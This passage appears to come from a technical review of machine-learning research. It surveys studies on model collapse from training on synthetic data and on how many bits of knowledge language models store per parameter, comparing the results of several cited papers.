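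A simplified mathematical model gives the same ranking. In a chain of linear models, the error after n generations, as a multiple of the first model's error, is

- n, if each new dataset replaces the last
- about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, if it replaces the last but keeps growing
- at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if the data accumulates

After ten generations these come to 10, 2.9 and 1.5. The first two grow without limit, while the third never exceeds 1.64.

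The TinyStories experiment is strong evidence against the claim that collapse is inevitable, because a single counterexample is enough to refute it, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen on the web. In the same paper, image models trained on accumulated data still got worse, though more slowly, so the result doesn't hold for every kind of model. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* cites work in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse, which is a reason not to extrapolate from 125 million parameters.

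### Later tests of model collapse

Theorists still disagree, partly because they define collapse differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays bounded. If the error stopped falling but never rose over a series of models, that would be collapse under the first definition but not the second.

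*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) analyses a toy model that repeatedly draws D samples from a distribution and refits the distribution to them. Total collapse is certain, but the expected number of generations it takes is proportional to D. With a billion samples per generation, total collapse would take on the order of billions of generations, though rare outcomes would disappear much sooner.

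*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest empirical test of this question, with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained on rephrased web pages showed no sign of collapse. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Textbook-style text written from scratch did worse. At 1 billion parameters, models trained on a mixture with one third textbook-style text overtook those trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on a mixture with two thirds did not.

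These results fit the advice to keep the original data. However, Kang and colleagues trained only one generation on synthetic text, so they did not test the loop. They also found that the advantage of the one-third textbook mixture seems to shrink as models get larger, so results from a small model would overstate it.

Models can also do well without any ordinary web text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models with 56 million to 13 billion parameters, trained entirely on synthetic text. Its 600-million-parameter model came within 4.7 points of Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, despite training on at least 80 times fewer tokens. It was weaker on tests that require broad web knowledge.

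The result in *It's All Training* seems to go further than that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who always kept the original stories. But its synthetic text came from some 58,000 Wikipedia articles, so it still depends on human writing. A theoretical paper, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), explains why this could work. A model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if the other model draws only on stable sources. Collapse occurs when information flows from models that have no stable source.

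### How many bits fit in a parameter?

In the last case, Allen-Zhu and TinyStories co-creator Yuanzhi Li measured how many facts a language model can store (*Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.3, 2024). They invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, and trained models on their biographies. Because the facts are random, their information can be counted exactly. A choice among 200 cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and a whole biography takes about 48 bits, not counting the name.

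Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. From this, they inferred that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, more than they estimated for English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got about 3.6. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, and nothing about one sequence helps to predict another. They calculated

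bits memorized = 11 × (number of tokens) − (bits needed to encode the same tokens using the model's predictions)

For each model, this total rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off. The highest value is the model's capacity.

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Biographies with random facts | Random tokens |
| What counts as stored | Facts about named people | Any information that helps to predict the training sequences |
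| Repetitions | 1,000 per fact | Tens of thousands near capacity |
| Bits per parameter | 2 | 3.6 |

The two numbers address different questions. Allen-Zhu and Li were interested in knowledge that a model can use. After suitable training, a model can answer a question about someone's birthday even though the biographies never contained that question. Morris and colleagues counted any improvement in predicting the exact training sequences, including partial information that no question could retrieve. They also trained their models on the same data far more times than Allen-Zhu and Li did. With just enough random sequences to fill a model with 6.9 million parameters, each sequence appears more than 50,000 times in training.

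Measured capacity varies with the experimental setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' method but had models memorize random labels, and found a capacity of 0.78 bits per parameter.

A capacity measured in these experiments shows that a model can store at least that much, but it isn't a true limit. Morris and colleagues say so explicitly, since training may not find the best possible parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote that models "can and only can" store 2 bits per parameter, but their experiments establish only that models can store that much.

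In ordinary training, the useful capacity could also be much lower. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk text. For facts that appeared 100 times, capacity fell from 1 bit per parameter to about 0.05. At that rate, the 7-billion-parameter model would store 0.35 billion bits instead of 14 billion. Marking the useful text with a special token raised capacity to about 0.5 bits per parameter, so the effect of junk depends on how developers prepare the data.

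### Capacity in large models

Morris and colleagues fitted a formula on small models that uses the ratio of model capacity to dataset size to predict how well someone can tell from the loss whether a model trained on a given text. To test whether it extrapolates, they trained larger models on web text in amounts chosen to give scores of 55, 75 and 95, where 50 is random guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, the scores were 55, 71 and 96. The predictions were quite good for a formula fitted on much smaller models, though with 125 million parameters the middle score was 66, nine points below the prediction.

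*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about real-world facts, from common knowledge to the research of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91). Newer models were not detectably more accurate than older models of the same size, even though small models have improved a lot at reasoning.

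This supports the idea that the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store. The fit looks somewhat better than it should, because Bojie Li (not the Li who co-authored TinyStories) dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. The result also doesn't confirm a capacity of 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter, since accuracy on a set of questions doesn't measure how many bits a model stores in total.

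A more specific finding from the biographies does seem to hold in large models. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that one using just 8.8% of its parameters at a time stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model of the same total size. Among the mixture-of-experts models that Bojie Li tested, total size also predicted factual knowledge better (R² = 0.67) than the number of parameters in use did (0.41).
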